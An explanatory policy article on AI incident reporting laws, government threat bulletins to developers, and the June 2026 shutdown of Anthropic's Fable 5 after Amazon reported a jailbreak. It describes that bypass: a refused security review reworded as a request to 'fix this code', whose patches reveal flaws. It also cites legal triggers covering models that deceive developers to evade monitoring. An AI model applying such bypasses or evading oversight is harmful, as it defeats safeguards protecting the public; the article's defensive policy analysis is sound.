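# Threat bulletins from regulators to AI developers

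## How AI incidents are reported, and what comes back to developers

A threat bulletin is a notice from a public authority that warns companies about a danger and tells them how they can guard against it. Cybersecurity agencies have sent such notices to software makers and network operators for decades. In artificial intelligence, the natural recipients are the developers who train models and the deployers who offer them as a service or build them into products. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some of these companies to report serious incidents to government. The same laws leave authorities almost entirely free to decide what, if anything, to tell companies in return.

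### What a bulletin might describe

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that the model answers anyway. A crude one asks the model to play a retired chemist telling a grandchild about their former work. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests.

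Many developers add a second defence called a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that scores each request and answer for danger and blocks those that score too high. If the chemist's story gets past the model's training, the classifier may still block the recipe before it reaches the user.

A misuse pattern is a recurring way people use a model to cause harm. For example, fraudsters pose as soldiers abroad, have a model write love letters to dozens of victims at once, and ask for money in the third week. An indicator is a specific sign of a threat that a defender can search for, such as the email domain those fraudsters use to register their accounts. A company can search its logs for an indicator the same day it receives it, but an analyst usually has to do some work on a misuse pattern before an automated system can look for it.

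Cybersecurity already has institutions that share such material. A computer emergency response team, or CERT (known as a CSIRT in EU law), receives reports of cyber incidents and sends out warnings. When a CERT learns that attackers are breaking into a common make of office router, it tells the organisations that own one which update to install. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, connects the members of one sector. The Multi-State ISAC, for instance, serves state and local governments in the United States, so after a ransomware attack on one county, it can warn the others.

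### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in AI policy often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

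The Forum describes information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It happens before any particular event and runs in several directions. It also depends on trust, because companies stop talking if they expect a fine, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because the law requires it. The Forum describes it as "uni-directional, typically industry → authority". Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, and the affected company's own staff do most of this work. For example, two safety teams that swap notes on a new jailbreak are sharing information. If the jailbreak then hurts people, a lawyer who files a form with the state is reporting the incident, and the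 engineers who block accounts and retrain the classifier are responding to it.

A threat bulletin fits the Forum's idea of information sharing, since governments are among the parties to it. But in the brief's example of sharing between a company and a government, the developer briefs the agency on a new capability or on early results from its own testing. The brief gives no example of an agency briefing a developer.

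The Forum represents companies bound by the reporting laws, and some of its advice would suit them, such as narrow definitions of an incident, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and sharing arrangements that do not accidentally trigger legal duties. But its description of reporting as one-way is fair, as the statutes below show. Reporting does not have to work this way, since EU cybersecurity and financial law already require authorities to respond to some of the companies that report to them.

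### Three things an authority could send back

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer discovers that a jailbreak of its model helped someone release a chemical that seriously injured sixty people. The developer reports this to an authority. What could the authority then do for developers?

The authority could write back to the company that reported an incident, for example to say that two other companies have seen the same wording in their logs, or which records investigators will want. Because the company already knows about the incident, the authority can go into detail without revealing much.

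The regulator could warn every company at risk. Other developers' models may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, so those developers need a quick warning with enough detail to test their own safeguards. The warning need not identify whose model failed first. This is the threat bulletin proper, and it is the hardest of the three to do well because each additional recipient could leak a working attack.

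Or the regulator could publish a summary some months later, stating how many reports it received that year and, for example, that one involved a chemical weapon. A summary helps legislators and the public follow trends. It is safe to publish largely because it leaves out the details an engineer would need to act.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

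- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

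The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

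A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

The state has few duties. The Office must review the reports that developers send, and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but other developers are not on that list. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information", leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. The law doesn't require the Office to reply to the company that reported or to warn anyone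 else, but it doesn't forbid this either, so the Office could decide to send its own warnings.

SB 53 requires feedback only on reports that staff make within the company. A large developer must run a channel through which staff can raise dangers anonymously, and must give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done about the danger. The bill doesn't require the state to respond to the reports it receives from developers.

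The state's intake page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, shows the same imbalance. It links developers to a secure portal for reporting AI incidents but does not mention a reply. It also offers Californian public bodies, such as county governments, free membership of the Multi-State ISAC, which provides cyber warnings.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to report under it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to an alert from the US law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has the same computing threshold and four kinds of incident as SB 53.

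The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets a much tighter deadline than California's law, giving a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office must review them, may forward them to other government bodies, and from 1 January 2028 must produce a yearly anonymised report for the governor and legislative leaders. It can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which gives it broader scope than California's law allows. As in California, the statute does not require anyone to reply to the reporting company or warn others.

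Two other parts of the New York law might later help information flow back to developers. Each large developer must register three contact people to receive inquiries from the office and other government entities, and the office could use the same contacts to send bulletins. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". This wording is loose enough that the office could plausibly use it to make developers share lessons after an incident, but it is harder to read as a promise that the office will send anything itself.

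The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the most capable models. Its *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or a safety component in a regulated product. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, in the country where it happened. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's guide, lists the harms that count: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

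The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling a product, under the EU's general market surveillance rules. National authorities must also notify the European Commission. Article 73 does not oblige the authority to give the provider feedback, or to alert other providers whose systems might fail in the same way. The provider does get back a reference number assigned by the authority. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a box for it.

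*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which governs Article 73, but postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Those sections now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, Article 73 took effect in August 2026 but will cover almost nothing until December 2027.

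The Omnibus also changed where some reports will go. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform, the provider will generally report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office must then "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the national authority where the provider is based, but this new duty does not require it to send information to developers.

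Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Office has had powers to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission has since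 issued a reporting template. The code consists of commitments by companies, and neither it nor Article 55 obliges the AI Office to answer a report or pass on a warning.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from | What the authority must send back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | 1 January 2026 | To the reporter: nothing. To others at risk: nothing. Yearly anonymised report to Legislature and Governor from 2027 |
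| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | 1 January 2027 | To the reporter: nothing. To others at risk: nothing. Yearly anonymised report to governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities or, in some cases, the AI Office | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice December 2027 and August 2028 | No feedback or warning; the draft form has room for a reference number |
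| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm, under the code | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Nothing |

If the developer in the chemical release example discovers the release and recognises it as a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027, it must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Neither state then has to contact a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The second developer might find some sign of the case in the yearly reports due from January 2028, about ten months later, but those reports would not name the company and probably would not describe the technique.

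Much of what would be worth putting in a bulletin never has to be reported to the two American authorities. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has used it meets none of the four reporting triggers. Three require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas a jailbreak is a user deceiving the model. A ransomware gang that steers a jailbroken model step by step would probably also fall outside the triggers, since the cyberattack provision covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The Frontier Model Forum favours leaving near misses and early signs to voluntary sharing, because it says broad mandatory triggers make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering the rest. That may well be right about reporting, but it means an authority that wanted to issue useful bulletins would have to draw mainly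 on its own testing, on intelligence, or on what companies chose to tell it.

### Informing and compelling

A bulletin leaves the decision to its readers, whereas an order is binding and so requires more legal procedure. Under the Omnibus, before the AI Office finds that a company has broken the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it has in mind. It can then order the company to correct the breach within a reasonable period, and the company must describe what it has done. If the company doesn't comply, daily penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover. The company can see the Office's file, within limits, and can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

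An authority can send a bulletin within hours and on incomplete evidence, which suits a threat that is still developing, but the authority cannot count on anyone to act on it.

Even if a bulletin orders nothing, ignoring it could help an authority prove a breach of the law. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. Under the recitals (the explanatory part of the law), adequate safeguards include correcting "observed or reported misuse", including jailbreaks. A provider that had received a bulletin describing a jailbreak of its own image generator could hardly claim later that nobody had reported it.

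## The June 2026 jailbreak report and the shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government confronted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about a jailbreak of its newest product. Amazon had warned officials about the jailbreak, and about a day later they issued an order that took two models offline worldwide. Nobody had filed an incident report, and the California and New York laws would not have required one because the jailbreak had hurt nobody.

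### The release on 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered any request to Fable that a safeguard classifier flagged. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

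A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic itself said it had received explicit approval (*They screwed us*, Axios, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests AI models) and private firms had also spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that UK AISI built a partial one within a few hours, for questions about vulnerabilities asked in a single message. So at least one government body knew of a gap before launch, and Anthropic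 had said publicly that some jailbreaks would get through.

### Amazon's finding and how it reached Washington

Days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and wrote a paper about it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and belongs to Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created some of the first programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

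The researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work, which took several manual steps.

This could help an attacker, who could give Fable someone else's code and compare the repaired version with the original to find the original's flaws. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, a detail missing from Moussouris's summary.

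According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, although the earlier *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) had found it unclear when the two companies first spoke. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. In Herrera and Nolan's account, he happened to mention the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him.

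A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, the government was already looking for weaknesses in Fable when Amazon reported one. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not say what those companies had found.

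By Thursday night, the administration had Amazon's report, and Anthropic probably had it too. But according to Anthropic, nobody had told it that the government considered the finding a threat to national security.

### The calls and the directive of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that officials had the National Security Agency (NSA) look at Amazon's findings, and felt afterwards that they had "proof". The official did not explain what the agency had concluded or why.

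At around noon, the administration asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a person close to the company says he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Three calls followed, which the two sides describe very differently. According to a senior White House official, the administration urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to taking the model down, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denies that there was any begging and says the company was given only a 90-minute deadline and "no details on the actual threat".

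Both accounts could be partly right. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. in Washington, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., which leaves time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. The main disagreement is over whether officials offered the company any way to keep the model online while it fixed the problem.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand was that Anthropic get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person, wherever they were, according to Bloomberg's copy, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. US export rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,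 and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all of them. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, as a US official confirmed to Axios in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

That night Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. But in the same statement it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had the technical finding by Friday evening at the latest. It says it lacked the government's explanation of why the finding was so dangerous.

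### How serious was it?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead on AI, made the administration's case publicly the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate such a weapon should therefore be considered serious.

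A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, which would be far worse than anything Moussouris described.

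Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any capability unique to Mythos. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones also found them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

The company has an interest in that result, but outside specialists broadly agreed. Moussouris argues that defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs and test the fixes, and that removing this ability would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that other models could do similar work. Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's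 paper, so their letter is better evidence about the other models than about the jailbreak.

Mowshowitz sets out a good reply to all of this, although he rejects it in this case. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry about the cage. GPT-5.5 may find the same bugs, but it does not have Mythos behind its safeguards. Anthropic's comparison cannot fully answer this reply because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It shows that the technique produced nothing special there, but not whether it could elsewhere.

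Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that could settle whether the jailbreak adds much. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Somebody who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable and Amazon's technique, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable does no better, the jailbreak adds little.

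### The joint review and the return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the first talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. The fullest account of what came next is from a US official, who told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem. According to the official, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, so the company made more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

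This was the first time in these events that the government clearly passed technical findings to the developer. It happened after the shutdown, and only Anthropic benefited. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no visibility into the discussions. Anthropic's tests, however, suggested that an OpenAI model could do the same things.

The heads of the agencies approved the changes one by one. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

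Lutnick attached conditions, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed.

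### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In Anthropic's view, the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so developers could not tell which findings to fix first and governments could not tell when to act. Once Fable was back, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, running from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, up to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

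An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
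- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair exists, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another. The rule makes it harder for a developer to downgrade an embarrassing finding after scoring it. It does less to stop a developer from giving low scores to begin with, and a zero for capability gain is enough to end the assessment.

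Anthropic illustrates that axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have ranked as severe. A jailbreak that got the same answer from a model today would rank as CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain too. The administration would be unlikely to accept that score. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were judging what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak got the model to do. The draft scale largely adopts Anthropic's approach, so it would give the two sides common terms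 without settling that disagreement. It could still have narrowed the argument in June by requiring anyone who gave a high score to name the capability the jailbreak unlocked.

### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also set out four commitments to the US government. They expand on its work with officials on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order asks developers to voluntarily let the government test advanced models before release.

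| Commitment | What Anthropic will provide | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Early access to models and their safeguards; staff to work beside government evaluators | Company to government |
| Rapid information on safeguards | Notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns; new safeguards for testing; threat intelligence before publication; participation in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Company to government, though a clearinghouse could also send information back |
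| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power and expertise in testing safeguards | Mostly company to government |
| A common industry standard | Tests, tools and good practice that the government can apply to other developers | Company to government, and from there to the industry |

Anthropic could hardly promise warnings on the government's behalf. But like these commitments, Lutnick's reported conditions don't require officials to tell the company what they learn. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff will no doubt pass on some of their results. But if another company calls the Treasury about a jailbreak next year, neither list obliges anyone to send Anthropic the details before a deadline starts to run.

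### Would a detailed bulletin have changed the outcome?

A bulletin that only described Amazon's technique would probably have changed little, because both sides already knew about the weakness and mainly disagreed about its severity. Amodei argued on Friday's calls that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, and his company thought the behaviour was useful to defenders.

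Anthropic may still have lacked important facts. It believed the government had received a report of only one potential jailbreak, but officials had heard from at least five other companies. If one of those companies had found something worse, Anthropic was responding to the wrong report, and a detailed bulletin could have mattered a great deal. Later events make this less likely, because after more than two weeks of joint work, Anthropic described only the Amazon technique and built its new classifier to block it. But this is Anthropic's account, and the officials who heard from the other companies have given only a vague one.

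The joint review also suggests that detailed findings can lead a developer to fix a problem even when it disputes the severity. Government testers told Anthropic that its changes fell short, and it kept working on them while maintaining that the original finding was minor. Its best models were offline at the time, so commercial pressure may explain the continued work more than the quality of the feedback does.

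The administration's distrust predated Amazon's report. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. If these motives strongly influenced the decision, even an excellent technical notice might not have kept the models online.

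It would have been better if the government had given Anthropic the NSA's reasoning on the Friday and stated clearly what a repaired model had to withstand. That might have persuaded Anthropic to suspend Fable for a few days while both sides ran tests. Mowshowitz thinks the government was wrong about the jailbreak, but says Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway while it argued. An agreed pause would not have affected Mythos's users, many of them defenders, because the alleged gap was in Fable's safeguards.

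Other developers had a stronger case for a bulletin, because they had not seen the paper. Just Security suggested in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps needed to deal with it, and the chance that other models had similar weaknesses. Such guidance would be close to a threat bulletin. By early July, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, on hold and was in daily technical talks with the government about releasing it. That would have weakened any argument from officials that no other model was yet powerful enough to need a bulletin.

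## The case for a government-run channel

During the dispute over Fable 5, US officials apparently knew things that Anthropic did not. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) takes this as a reason to build a proper channel. Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

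### What a government can offer

A developer can see what people type into its model, but it often doesn't know who they are or what else they are doing. Suppose a user asks thirty questions about growing a certain bacterium in large tanks. The user might work for a vaccine maker or might be helping to build a weapon, and the developer may not be able to tell which from its logs. An intelligence agency, however, might know that the user's email address belongs to a front company that has just bought fermenters for a foreign weapons programme.

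Governments also hold much of the knowledge about what is dangerous. To build a classifier for nuclear questions, a developer needs to know which answers would really help a bomb designer, and much of that is secret. A 2025 blog post by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a partnership that addresses this problem, in which the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Hersman thinks biology needs something similar soon. Companies can learn from cyberattacks, which happen every day, but biological attacks are rare, so companies have few cases of their own to study.

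A government can also combine reports from several companies. A criminal group might plan an attack with one company's model, write the code with a second and translate the ransom note with a third. Each company would see something mildly suspicious, and only someone with all three reports could recognize the attack.

An agency can also send bulletins to companies that no industry group includes, whether or not they have paid a subscription or have their competitors' trust. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the thousands of deployers that build products on other companies' models.

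Hersman adds a legal argument. Export control laws restrict who may receive information that would help someone build a weapon, so a developer that describes a chemical weapons jailbreak to a rival risks civil penalties or prosecution. Antitrust law can also make companies nervous about pooling any information, so their lawyers see silence as the safer choice. An official body with clear rules about who may receive which information could change that, although Hersman accepts that Congress may have to amend some export rules.

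These arguments are strongest for threats involving foreign states and weapons, where the government knows things that companies can't find out. They are weaker for ordinary jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers found the Fable bypass without help from an intelligence agency, and other developers would have learned about it sooner if Amazon had told them directly. A government that can see what is happening at many companies helps developers only if it shares that information, and in June officials mostly did not share it until the models were offline.

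### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman proposes a permanent body, the AI Threat Fusion Center, to pass classified information both ways between intelligence agencies and the leading AI companies. In intelligence work, "fusion" means combining reports from many sources into one picture.

Suppose the CIA learns that a foreign laboratory is using American models to get past a difficult step in making a toxin. Under Hersman's plan, the center's analysts would compare this intelligence with what companies had reported, test whether current models help with that step, and write an assessment. They would then prepare a less secret version for the companies, whose staff could search their logs, adjust their classifiers, and report any suspicious accounts through the same channel. The center would also advise on whether publishing particular scientific data would be hazardous, and issue warnings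 during a crisis.

The channel would need secure offices, secure computers and staff with security clearances. Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so she wants a small core of cleared experts, with other specialists briefed once on a single matter. Companies would lend staff on rotation and share the costs, partly because government salaries can't match theirs. She also mentions a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, for a "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up when needed.

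Hersman wants firewalls between the center and the government's enforcement and intelligence work. Regulators and police could not use the shared data to punish anyone, and the center would neither collect foreign intelligence nor enforce domestic law. Companies would send in suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not proprietary information or user logs that identify people. Companies and government would govern the center together, so that neither side could take information without sharing its own. She models the legal protections for Americans' data on those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies.

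The rule about user logs makes it more important for the center to send information back to developers. If companies can't send the center their users' email addresses, its analysts can't match one of those addresses to the front company with the fermenters. A center that only collected reports would therefore miss the match. To find it, the analysts would have to send the front company's address to developers and let each one search its own records.

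The firewall against punishment is harder to make work. Suppose the center had existed in June and Amazon had reported the Fable jailbreak to it. Hersman's rule would have barred officials from using the report for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". But the administration presented its export controls as an urgent national security measure, and it could have argued that they were not a punishment. Unless the center's founding rules covered such orders, the firewall would have failed in the case that prompted the proposal. Amodei might still have been better off, because Anthropic staff with security clearances could have seen the NSA's reasoning before the order arrived.

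Hersman does not choose an agency to host the center, but treats that as one of the first decisions. She would start with biological risks and add other topics and companies later. Allies would join through looser arrangements, because she thinks a fully joint body would take too long to negotiate. The first version would be small and a little improvised. That seems right given how fast models are improving, but it would exclude many deployers for years.

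### Lighter and earlier proposals

CSET's plan is cheaper because it would use channels that already exist or that others have suggested: the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the Frontier Model Forum, as a single point of contact for security agencies; and perhaps a new ISAC for AI. CAISI or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive sensitive information about models and pass it to whoever needs it. Among threats to the companies themselves, CSET worries most that China will steal the weights of American models, so much of what it wants agencies to share is ordinary cyber intelligence and advice on guarding secure facilities. It also notes that AI companies have asked for easier contact with national security agencies.

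The two plans differ on how to handle secret intelligence. CSET accepts that agencies will withhold some of it to protect their sources, and suggests that they offer good security practice in those cases. Hersman thinks the companies need this secret material most, and that no existing body has the legal authority, computers and cleared staff to handle it. Both could be right about different threats. Agencies could share a fraud gang's email domains through CSET's channels next week, but not the foreign laboratory's toxin problem.

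Other proposals also tend to favor a government role. IAPS's national security playbook, as Hersman summarizes it, calls for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". She also cites *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which recommends that the government share more information with the AI industry. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is about theft, sets out five levels of security. The highest should withstand attacks by the most capable states, and the report says companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

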